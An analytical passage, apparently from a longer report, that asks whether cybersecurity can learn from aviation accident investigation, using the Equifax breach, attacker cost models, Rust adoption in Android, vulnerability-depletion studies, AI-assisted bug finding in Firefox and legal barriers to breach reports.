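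The Equifax breach affected at least 145.5 million people in the United States, according to GAO. The usual total of 148 million adds 2.4 million people whom Equifax identified in March 2018, some of whom it had already counted.

If the breach is a chain of causes, the obvious way to break it is at the first link, by patching Struts. House investigators quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report* say the missing patch left Equifax's systems at risk for 145 days. Equifax had also tried to end the explanation at the missing patch. Engadget's *House committee says Equifax data breach was 'entirely preventable'* (2018) reports that the company tried to blame the breach on one technician.

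Patching in March might well have prevented the theft in May, but only a very quick patch could have kept everyone out. Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018), a blog post on the House findings, says Equifax's security team asked staff on 9 March to apply the patch within 48 hours. The first scan by outsiders came the next day, before that deadline. Patching Struts would also do nothing about the next flaw in another program.

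### The same breach as a set of failed defences

GAO attributes the breach to failures in identifying the flaw, detecting the intruders, separating the databases and controlling access to sensitive data. It also says Equifax had not limited how often anyone could query a database. SC Media's *Equifax the Log4Shell lesson we failed to learn* counts more than 30 failed controls. The main failures are below.

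| Defence | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to staff | The mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the patch never got the message | GAO |
| Scan for the flaw | It missed the portal because of the directory in which it ran | Surfing Complexity |
| Rule for detecting attacks | Staff wrote a faulty rule and did not test it | SC Media |
| Firewall for web applications | The portal did not have one | Kabanov and Madnick |
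| Separation of databases | Intruders could get from the portal to unrelated databases | GAO |
| Protection of passwords | Equifax stored some of them unencrypted | GAO |
| Limit on queries | There was none | GAO |
| Inspection of encrypted traffic | A certificate had expired, so traffic passed through unread | GAO |

The expired certificate was a latent condition in Reason's sense. Equifax had installed a device to look for malicious traffic, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect anything encrypted. Sources disagree about when the certificate expired. GAO says about 10 months before the breach, Kabanov and Madnick say November 2016, and the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says Equifax had left it expired for 19 months. By all three accounts, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic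 when the thieves arrived. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical parts of its network.

When staff finally replaced the certificate on 29 July, they saw signs of an intrusion, and they took the portal offline the next day. A valid certificate might have shortened the theft from months to days, though it would not have kept the attackers out.

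On this model, patching is one defence among many, and the best investments are defences that work even if nobody knows about the flaw. Separating the databases would have confined an intruder to the portal's own data, and limiting queries would have slowed the theft, however the intruder got in.

It is harder to say how much a missing defence contributed. Kabanov and Madnick think a web application firewall could have prevented the incident. At the workshop on a cyber NTSB, some participants wanted investigators to consider controls that an organisation lacked, while others feared that this would invite speculation. The vents missing from the DC-10 are a precedent for considering missing controls. But the case for vents rested on visible damage to the floor, and breach investigators would need comparable evidence that a firewall would have stopped the attack.

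### The same breach as a failure of control

Several of the failures in the table look less independent considering who was supposed to notice them. Equifax had lost track of who looked after the portal, where the flawed software was and which certificates had expired. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one underlying problem defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Adding another safeguard may not help much if the same organisation will neglect it too.

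Kabanov and Madnick adapted Leveson's CAST method to look for problems of this kind. They list the dangerous states the system could enter and the constraint that should have prevented each one. Then they map who was responsible for enforcing each constraint, ask why enforcement failed, look for flaws in the arrangement as a whole, and recommend changes. One constraint is that the company must find and patch critical flaws. Equifax's security team had ordered this, but managers had no reliable way of learning that nobody had carried out the order on the portal.

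The House committee found that Equifax's IT management had no clear lines of authority and a gap between the people who made policy and those who carried it out. Before the breach, the chief security officer reported to the company's top lawyer, while the chief information officer reported to the chief executive. Equifax had also made 18 acquisitions in ten years, and its systems had become complicated and outdated.

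On this model, the fix is to change how the company is run. GAO reports that Equifax set up a process to confirm that staff had dealt with known flaws, and created the post of chief information security officer, who reports directly to the chief executive. GAO did not test whether these changes worked. In a complaint that Kabanov and Madnick cite, the state of Indiana says Equifax suffered a breach almost every year from 2010 to 2017, which is some reason to think the problem went beyond one patch.

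Readers of the House report disagreed about how well it explained the breach. Schneier (2018), in *Congressional Report on the 2017 Equifax Data Breach*, praised its root cause analysis, while Surfing Complexity found it frustrating. Kabanov and Madnick say that the official reports did not focus on why the defences failed. That seems slightly unfair to the House committee, which did examine the company's management. But the committee also called the breach "entirely preventable". Cook would be wary of that phrase, because he argues that people who know how an accident ended overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

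### What the attacker's intent adds

In February 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax breach. The charges matter to courts and diplomats, but they gave Equifax nothing to repair. The company had reported its main fixes by 2018, when GAO still described the first intruders as "unidentified individuals".

"A criminal did it" correctly explains why the data was stolen, but an investigation that stops there is even less useful than one that stops at "pilot error", because an airline can at least retrain its pilots. Kabanov and Madnick use a list of seven attack phases from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and find something that Equifax could have controlled in six of them. The exception is the phase in which attackers prepare their malicious software, which often happens outside the victim's systems.

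So a breach investigation has to explain why the defences failed, much as a crash investigation does. Madnick (2022) complains in *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story* that news stories about cyberattacks usually concentrate on what happened and include almost nothing about why.

Intent still affects the investigation. In Reason's model the holes usually line up by chance, so an accident that needs many holes should be rare. An intruder can search for a way through, as someone did at Equifax two days after the warning about Struts. Unlike a cracked turbine blade, an intruder can also destroy evidence on purpose. Equifax could work out what had been taken partly because the attackers had not erased the logs of their commands.

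### Does aviation remove causes?

The first premise is roughly right if "causes" means contributing factors, and wrong if it means that each crash has a root cause for investigators to find and remove. Investigators identify several contributing factors, and regulators change some of them, usually ones that a manufacturer or an airline can address.

Aviation also often leaves a cause in place and guards against its effects. The ground-proximity warning that the FAA required after the 1974 TWA crash does not stop crews from misunderstanding a clearance, but it alerts them whatever mistake has brought them close to the ground. This weakens Lenguito's contrast with security, because defenders can also guard against effects without eliminating attackers. For example, a limit on database queries guards against theft whichever flaw let the intruder in. Unlike terrain, however, an intruder who learns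 about the limit can adapt to it by querying more slowly.

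## What changes when the cause of failure adapts

Premises 2 and 3 in the case against copying aviation are that the causes of accidents don't respond to fixes, whereas attackers do. A small worked example suggests that fixes can still accumulate in security, even against an attacker who responds to every one, although the premises seem to imply that they can't.

### Five hazards and five attack routes

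Suppose five independent hazards cause 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 accidents per million flights, or 10.5 in total (these numbers are invented). Engineers who remove the first hazard cut the total to 6.5. They would prevent the same four accidents per million flights if they removed it last, because removing one hazard doesn't make another grow.

Suppose an attacker has five possible routes into a company's network, which cost 10, 12, 15, 40 and 200 to use, and a breach pays 50. The attacker takes the cheapest route and makes a profit of 40. If the company closes that route, the attacker pays 12 for the next one and still makes 38, so the number of attacks stays the same.

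| Fixes made | Accidents per million flights | Cheapest open route | Attacker's profit | Attacks continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| 1 | 6.5 | 12 | 38 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.5 | 15 | 35 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 200 | Loss of 150 | No |
| 5 | 0 | None | None | No |

After three fixes, the engineers have prevented 86 percent of accidents, while the company suffers as many breaches as it did at the start. But the company's fixes have cut the attacker's profit from 40 to 10, and the fourth fix ends the attacks, which it can do only because the three cheaper routes are already closed. Fixes can therefore raise an attacker's costs for a long time before they reduce breaches, and anyone who judged the security team by counting breaches during that time would call its work a failure.

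The order of the fixes also matters more in security. Engineers gain something from removing any hazard, even a minor one. If a company closes the route that costs an attacker 40 while the one that costs 10 is still open, it gains nothing yet. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* summarises a related argument by Ross Anderson, who studied the economics of security. Anderson argued that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who has to find only one, while the defender has to find them all.

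The example makes the company's position look better than it would be, for two reasons. First, Haleliuk warns that a control can itself give attackers a new route. If the company closes the first route with a device that costs 11 to break into, it raises the attacker's costs by only 1. Second, the attacker's costs can fall. If a new hacking tool cuts the cost of the last route from 200 to 45, breaches become profitable again even though the company has made four fixes. Aviation's fixes can also become inadequate, as the helicopter chart for Washington did when traffic grew, but no attacker was searching that chart for gaps.

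### Attackers with different payoffs

Attacks stop suddenly in the example because every attacker would gain the same 50 from a breach. Real attackers range from teenagers to intelligence services. Suppose there are 100 of them, and that 30 would gain 11 from a breach, 25 would gain 14, 20 would gain 30, 20 would gain 50, and five would gain 500. At first a breach is worthwhile for all of them. After the first fix, the cheapest route costs 12, so the 30 who would gain only 11 give up. The next three fixes leave 45, 25 and then five attackers.

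That decline looks much like the one for accidents, but the attackers who remain have the most to gain. Four fixes remove 95 percent of the attackers, yet the combined value of the breaches still worth attempting falls by only 48 percent, from 4,780 to 2,500. If harm to victims rises with the attacker's gain, counting attacks overstates the improvement.

Limited budgets would also make the decline gradual. An attacker with 120 to spend can afford 12 attacks that cost 10 each, but only three that cost 40 each. Breaches would therefore start to fall with the first fix, even while each attack remained profitable.

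### Two safeguards that fail together

Calculations of how reliable backup systems are depend even more on whether failures are accidental. *Redundancy* means giving a system more than one way to do the same job, so it can survive losing one. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control channels, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion.

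Aviation regulators rely on this kind of multiplication. Their guidance for large aircraft sets a target of no more than about one failure per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic system failure. Regulators reasoned that serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. They then divided that tenth among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure. Nobody could demonstrate such a low rate by testing a single part, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. But two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would together beat the target by a factor of ten.

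They would do so only if they were independent. If one in every 100 channel failures comes from something that also disables the other channel, such as a software error in both, the pair fails about once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the target. This is a common-cause failure, as when neglect weakened several of Equifax's defences at once. The DC-10's control cables ran beneath the same floor, so a single collapse could damage them together. Engineers guard against such failures by, for example, routing cables separately or having different teams write the software for each channel.

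An attacker makes the problem worse, because one attack works on both channels if they run the same flawed software. The figure of 1 in 10 billion then no longer applies, since it is the chance of both channels failing together by accident, and an attacker can cause both failures deliberately. Even if the channels have different flaws, an attacker who knows both flaws can exploit them at the same time.

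Using different designs still helps against an attacker, but less than it does against accidental failure. In the earlier example the routes were alternatives, so the attacker paid only for the cheapest. An attacker who has to get through several layers of defence pays for each one. Two identical layers might cost little more than 10 to defeat, since the same method works on both, while two different layers might cost 10 plus 12, or 22. The second, different layer roughly doubles the attacker's cost, whereas a second independent channel makes an accidental failure 100,000 times less likely.

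Shared products create the same weakness across companies. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, recall an early argument by the security analyst Dan Geer and others that Microsoft's dominance was a risk to everyone because all its customers' machines had the same flaws. The VPN devices that Haleliuk mentions in Venture in Security are a more recent case. In the worked example, no attacker would spend 200 to break into one company and gain 50. If the same attack works on ten companies, it earns 500, and the most expensive route becomes profitable.

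### Card fraud moves online

When chip cards made counterfeiting harder, attackers shifted to online purchases. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data much less useful in a shop. But the chip doesn't protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website.

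British shops switched to chip cards in the mid-2000s. According to the UK payments industry's figures, fraud losses on purchases made by internet, phone or post rose from about £150 million in 2004 to about £330 million in 2008. Fraud on lost and stolen cards roughly halved over the same period. Total card fraud fell from about £505 million in 2004 to about £430 million in 2006, then rose to about £610 million in 2008. Thieves had also begun using copied British cards in countries whose shops still read the magnetic stripe.

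This supports premise 3, though some of the rise in online fraud would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. By 2011, after banks had improved their checks on online payments and more countries had adopted chips, total losses were down to about £340 million, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that fixes never produce cumulative progress. The pattern is close to the worked example, in that the first fix brought little overall benefit until other fixes had closed the routes that thieves moved to.

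People who look for flaws legally also switch targets. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws to software makers. They had no access to the model but had to compete with firms that did. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in code from other vendors outside China.

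Part of that fall may continue an earlier trend, and the researchers are not criminals. But attackers also look for profitable flaws, so they too have reason to move away from code that others have searched thoroughly. If they do, software makers without such tools could face more attacks.

### Old flaws that still work

Attackers need to change their current routes only if defenders close them. At the workshop on a cyber version of the NTSB, Knake and colleagues listed the "intelligent adversary problem" among the issues they could not resolve. They also asked how quickly the "physics" of attacks really changes.

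Recent data suggest that many attackers can still rely on familiar methods. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of breaches, and the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Stolen passwords and other credentials had been the most common way in since the study began, but in this edition software vulnerabilities overtook them. Vulnerabilities accounted for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The law firm Mintz, in *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), describes these as known vulnerabilities. Because attackers also exploit unpublished flaws, the 31 percent is better read as the maximum share of breaches that began with a known one.

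Mosk looked at vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 and recorded when the first public evidence of an attack on each one appeared. For the Glasswing firms, attackers were already using 57 percent of the exploited flaws on the day of publication. The figure was 25 percent for Chinese firms, many of whose exploited flaws are in routers and cameras. It was 41 percent for the thousands of vendors outside his comparison groups, and the first evidence of an attack on the other 59 percent of their exploited flaws came after publication. These are shares of flaws, and the shares of attacks could be quite different, since criminals can use one old flaw thousands of times.

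Defenders often leave such flaws open. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to figures from Verizon's study cited by the blog Hive Security (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI.

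Many companies have not yet closed their equivalent of the route that costs 10 in the worked example. Their breaches support Song's complaint more than they support premise 3. But premise 3 could still be true of the attackers behind them, who might switch routes as soon as a company installed the patch.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

A company that closes one route at a time gives the attacker time to switch to another. It would do better to close several at once, which is possible when they share a cause. Many vulnerabilities in older software are *memory-safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, as CrowdStrike's Falcon did in the 2024 outage. Programmers who use C or C++ have to prevent such errors themselves, while the newer language Rust prevents most of them automatically.

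Google has been writing more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Google (2022) reported that about 21 percent of new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in any of Android's Rust code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities across Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, reports in *Rust in Android* that they made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

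Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. The C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had much longer to search that code. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain most of it.

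Google treated that one flaw as a near miss. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a component for reading images, in "unsafe" code, where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Unsafe code makes up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, provided a second safeguard that would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw. It places forbidden zones next to large blocks of memory, so a program that runs past the edge of a block crashes. Google's review found that the crash reports did not make the cause clear. The company corrected them and planned more training on unsafe code.

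This is close to aviation's method, which also includes studying failures that harmed nobody. Knake and colleagues were sceptical of advice to rewrite code in a safer language, but Google found a version of it that took less work, by concentrating on new code and leaving much of the old code in place.

Attackers can't defeat Rust's checks by changing their methods, so premise 2 holds for this fix much as it does for a stronger cargo door. They can still look for other kinds of flaw, which now account for more than 80 percent of Android's total, or steal a password. The figures count vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so they show that Google closed many routes but not how much harder it now is for an attacker to get in by the easiest route left.

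### Whether fixing flaws uses up the supply

Most security work still consists of finding and fixing flaws one by one. Whether this makes software safer depends partly on how many remain. In Geer's framing, each fix removes a meaningful share of vulnerabilities if they are sparse but hardly matters if they are dense.

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, presented his paper on the question in 2004 and published a journal version in 2005. His starting point is that publishing a flaw has a cost, because many users install the fix slowly and attackers learn about the flaw in the meantime. Publishing therefore pays only if attackers were likely to find the flaw themselves. If they find it first, they exploit it privately for a while, and public exploitation follows once the news gets out. With *p* as the chance that attackers would rediscover the flaw, publishing reduces the expected harm only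 if:

*p* × (cost of private exploitation + cost of public exploitation) > cost of public exploitation

If private exploitation does a quarter as much harm as public exploitation, for instance, *p* has to exceed 80 percent. In a program with a huge number of flaws, the chance that attackers find any particular one is small. So Rescorla looked for signs that the number of remaining flaws was falling.

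He took vulnerabilities from a US government database and worked out how old each was when someone reported it. If a program's flaws were running out, reports should have become rarer as it aged. He found no clear decline for any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. In his best case, which ignores known biases in the data, half the flaws disappear in about two and a half years, though he gives three and a half elsewhere in the paper. He could not rule out zero depletion.

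Rescorla suggested putting only somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into faster patching and recovery, and he exempted research into new classes of vulnerability. He also acknowledged that he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. If more people search, they can keep finding flaws at the same rate even as fewer remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

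Whelan (2004) replied to Rescorla on a security mailing list with the analogy of a man in a leaking boat who starts to bail, sees that the water level isn't falling, and decides to trim the sails instead. This is a good objection for software that keeps changing, where programmers add new flaws as fast as others remove them. It is weaker against Rescorla's own test, because he studied particular releases, whose flaws were all there from the start.

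Andy Ozment tested the same idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code for security. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs of depletion, but a larger study, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, led him to say that depletion began later and went more slowly than he had thought. The larger study covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported, 62 percent had been there since the first version. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer with time, although half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

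In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. On this evidence, Rescorla was too pessimistic about old code that people keep auditing, but he was right that improvement takes years, which gives attackers plenty of time.

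### What AI-driven discovery changes

The argument resumed in 2026 with much larger numbers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and that an early version of a later model, Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all".

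Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim to have proved that vulnerabilities are infinite. They wrote a C program with 11 flaws that produces a new module with five more each time it runs, so there are 11 + 5*k* flaws after *k* runs. Every module can have its own entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. The total grows without limit because the program keeps adding flawed code. The proof is valid for all the software that anyone could write, but it doesn't contradict Holley, who was talking about one browser.

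*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the supply more usefully, as a pool of undiscovered flaws. New code adds flaws to the pool, and they leave it when they are discovered or when old code is retired or simplified. The pool eventually empties if nobody adds flaws, but if developers keep adding them, it settles at a level where flaws leave as fast as they enter.

Suppose, again for illustration, that developers add 100 flaws a year and searchers find a fifth of the pool of undiscovered flaws each year. The pool settles at 500, because a fifth of 500 is 100. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, reports at first jump to about 200 a year. The pool then shrinks to 250, and reports fall back to 100 a year. Someone who compared only the number of reports before and after would see no lasting change, even though half the undiscovered flaws had gone.

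The 271 flaws in Firefox therefore don't settle the dispute. We would expect a better search to produce a jump in reports whether the pool of flaws is large or small. Holley would have stronger evidence if repeated searches with equally capable models found fewer and fewer flaws in the same code.

Flaws also still have to be fixed after they are found. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software can't expand their capacity to check reports and fix flaws as fast as AI can produce new reports. Mosk found no slowdown in fixes for flaws that became public. But Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, and most had not yet been published. Mosk estimates that the Glasswing firms published only about 470 additional vulnerabilities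 a month, so a backlog of unpublished flaws may be building up.

His study also gives the most direct test so far of Rescorla's worry that publishing flaws helps attackers. Relative to Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they published. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Exploits are too rare for a precise estimate, so Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction.

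That is mildly reassuring about the risk of publishing, but it doesn't show the benefit that Mozilla hopes for. If defenders were finding flaws just before attackers did, the number of *zero-days*, flaws exploited before they become public, should fall. It had not fallen by the end of the study. Mosk points out that, before the project began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so any effect would take longer to appear.

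Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. The advantage also depends on how long attackers lack comparable models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. With such a model, attackers could need much less effort to use the difficult routes in the worked example, including some that defenders had considered safe to leave open.

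## What can be learned from rare accidents and from frequent attacks

According to Premise 4, the number of attacks is an obstacle because nobody can investigate thousands a week in depth. But frequency should also be an advantage, since people usually learn faster from daily events than from events that happen once in ten years.

### What a million safe flights prove

Suppose an airline has flown a million times without a fatal accident. If the true risk per flight is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the record less than 5 percent likely, which here means anything above about three in a million. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The airline can be fairly confident that its true rate is below three fatal accidents per million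 flights, but it can't claim much more.

That is a weak result by aviation's standards. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or about 0.18 per million. An airline with ten times that rate would still have about a one in six chance of flying a million times without a fatal crash. To show by counting alone that it was no worse than average, an airline would need about 17 million flights in a row without a fatal crash.

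Counting accidents is also a slow way to check whether a fix worked. A fix that halved the world's rate would reduce fatal accidents from seven a year to three or four on average. But even without any improvement, about 8 percent of years would have three or fewer.

Because accidents are rare, investigators work out how each one happened. When a DC-10's door blew out over Windsor, they established from that one case that a handler could force the door's handle shut, and every DC-10 had the same kind of door. But investigators can't tell from a single case how common a danger is. To find that out after the Washington collision, the NTSB's investigators used radar records of thousands of flights that had ended safely.

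### What ten thousand phishing messages prove

Phishing messages try to trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. Suppose a company receives 10,000 of them in a month, and 120 recipients type their passwords into a fake website. The attackers' success rate is 1.2 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.012 × 0.988 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points either way.

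The company can also run experiments. Suppose it had added a warning banner to a random half of the messages, and 45 of the 120 victims had seen the banner and 75 had not. The attack would have succeeded on 0.9 percent of the messages with the banner and 1.5 percent of those without it. The difference of 0.6 points has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the banner probably helped. All the world's airlines together would need at least five years of flights before a safety change and five after it to detect the same proportional drop in fatal accidents.

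But the margin of error accounts only for chance. It is valid only if next month's messages are like this month's. If attackers start phoning staff with a cloned voice, the 1.2 percent can't be used to predict how many will give in. The 120 successes must also be separate events. If 100 of them came from one unusually convincing message, the rate reflects that message more than how easily staff are fooled in general.

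How soon such figures go out of date depends on what they measure. Knake and colleagues note that people often call security fast-moving but rarely quantify the claim. They also note that broad types of attack, such as phishing for passwords, seem to change quite slowly. A success rate for phishing in general should therefore stay useful longer than one for a particular phishing trick.

More harmful incidents are also rarer. Most stolen passwords don't lead to a disaster, and a company might suffer a serious breach once in a decade. If it has gone five years without one, it can conclude from the rule of three only that its average is probably below 0.6 a year. The company has even less evidence about the events that matter most to it than the airline does.

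Premise 4 is therefore true, but it doesn't rule out aviation's method. The NTSB doesn't investigate every event in depth, and security could likewise count most attacks and study a few breaches closely. Knake and colleagues want both, and one of the questions they list for statistics is which common defences make no difference.

### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

Frequent feedback helps only if people see the result of what they did. A pilot who lands badly feels it at once, but a company whose defences have failed may notice nothing, because the intruder tries to stay hidden. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites an IBM figure of 181 days on average to discover a data breach and another 60 to resolve it. Defenders see the attacks their controls have blocked soonest, so everyday experience teaches them most about attacks they can already stop.

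The people who should learn from a breach may also have left their jobs. Knake and colleagues report that chief information security officers at large companies stay in the job for 26 months on average, which they link to the habit of blaming one person for a breach.

### Banks and their phantom withdrawals

The main alternative to adaptation as an explanation for repeated breaches is that companies lack feedback. On this view, they repeat mistakes because they don't hear about other companies' mistakes and have little reason to correct their own. Ross Anderson argued this in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a paper about systems that protect information with codes. He began with air crashes, which make front-page news, and flying instructors pass on their lessons.

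Designers of codes had nothing similar, because their main customers were governments that hid their failures. Anderson compares this to publishing accident reports for piston-engined aircraft while keeping the causes of all jet crashes secret. Early in the Second World War, Germany read British naval codes with the same techniques the British had used against Germany in the First World War.

Banks were the next largest users of codes, so Anderson studied fraud at cash machines. Customers suing British banks over withdrawals they denied making had hired him as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature. The frauds he studied were not a random sample, and his clients wanted to show that the banks were at fault.

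He found that designers had prepared for skilled codebreakers, but most fraud came from poor implementation and management. By his estimate, a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect staff to steal them about twice every working day. At another bank, managers used a contractor's laptop to create a secret key that they shared with Visa. The contractor, who said he did it only for fun, had set the laptop to record everything, and he used the key to uncover the one that protected customers' PINs.

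The banks got plenty of feedback from complaints about "phantom withdrawals", but they misread it. They argued that a computer security problem would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home pointed to a careless customer. Thefts by branch staff also involved local machines, so complaints about them made the banks more confident in their systems.

The banks also kept no central records of complaints. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. During the lawsuit this estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000, an error rate over 40 times the original. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of customers who used a machine every week for 50 years would experience an error.

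American banks had more reason to find their mistakes, because they had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was lying. False claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, and Anderson credits the rule with encouraging better security, including cameras. He doesn't compare fraud rates in the two countries, so he doesn't show how much fraud the American rule prevented.

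Anderson concluded that computer security should follow aviation, which improves through constant feedback and relies on trained people. But he thought the field was following railway signalling, where automatic interlocks leave the driver little to decide.

### What lawyers keep out of writing

The lawsuit against the British banks revealed their error rate, but the prospect of a lawsuit can also lead a company to write less down. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people, mostly in the United States: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. In the first stage, they drew up 12 general statements about how insurers shape the response to a breach and tested them at an online workshop. Participants rejected one, that companies often replace their investigators halfway through. The second stage concentrated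 on lawyers, who would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them written summaries and asked for comments.

A company with cyber insurance typically reports a breach to its insurer's hotline. A law firm usually runs the hotline and recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The lawyer often hires them on the company's behalf, because if a lawyer directs the investigation, the company can argue that it doesn't have to disclose the findings in a US lawsuit. Each side in such a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, but communications needed for legal advice and material prepared for litigation are often exempt.

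Courts don't always accept this, so many lawyers prefer that no report exist. One told the researchers that if litigation is likely, "we don't produce a report". Another used to have reports written about 75 percent of the time, but went without them at least 75 percent of the time after a ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One. When investigators do write a report, lawyers may edit it line by line. One investigator described a long argument over whether to call a server vulnerable.

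Most lawyers also wanted recommendations delivered orally or in slides. A plaintiff can use a written list of fixes to argue that the company could have prevented the breach or, if it then ignored the advice, that it was negligent. Technical investigators replied that a written report helps a security team get money for repairs. A sizeable minority of the lawyers thought oral advice was less likely to be carried out, but most did not.

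Insurers see claims from many companies, so they should be able to learn more than any single victim. But one of the largest US cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. Woods and Böhme say in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* that insurers have failed to reward prevention partly because they don't know which investments reduce risk. Without written findings, insurers can count losses but can't link them to missing defences.

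*Lessons Lost* documents lawyers' advice better than the effects of that advice. The researchers did not measure whether companies with written reports suffer fewer later breaches, and they did not record how many people declined to be interviewed. Still, lawyers had little reason to exaggerate how much they keep out of writing. In a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, a security engineer who helped write up the workshop on a cyber NTSB, also names fear of lawsuits as the main reason people in security learn too little.

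The lawyers' advice is reasonable for each client, but it prevents everyone else from learning from the breach. Woods and colleagues suggest new legal protection for the findings of breach investigations. They recognise that this would make it harder for consumers to win damages from careless companies, so they suggest it could come with a duty to document and share specific evidence. Some states have taken a different approach. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes an Oklahoma law, in force since January 2026, that spares companies civil penalties if they used reasonable safeguards and gave notice of the breach. The law reduces what a company may have to pay, but the lawyers in the study were worried about what a plaintiff could read.

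Secrecy also can't explain every repeated breach. Equifax had a public warning about Struts and a patch to install. Industry participants told Knake and colleagues that they already knew what goes wrong and how to fix it. The missing lesson in such cases is why companies don't apply a known fix. Patches can be risky and take longer to install than expected, and a company may not bear enough of the cost of a breach to make the work worthwhile.

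### Who pays for a breach

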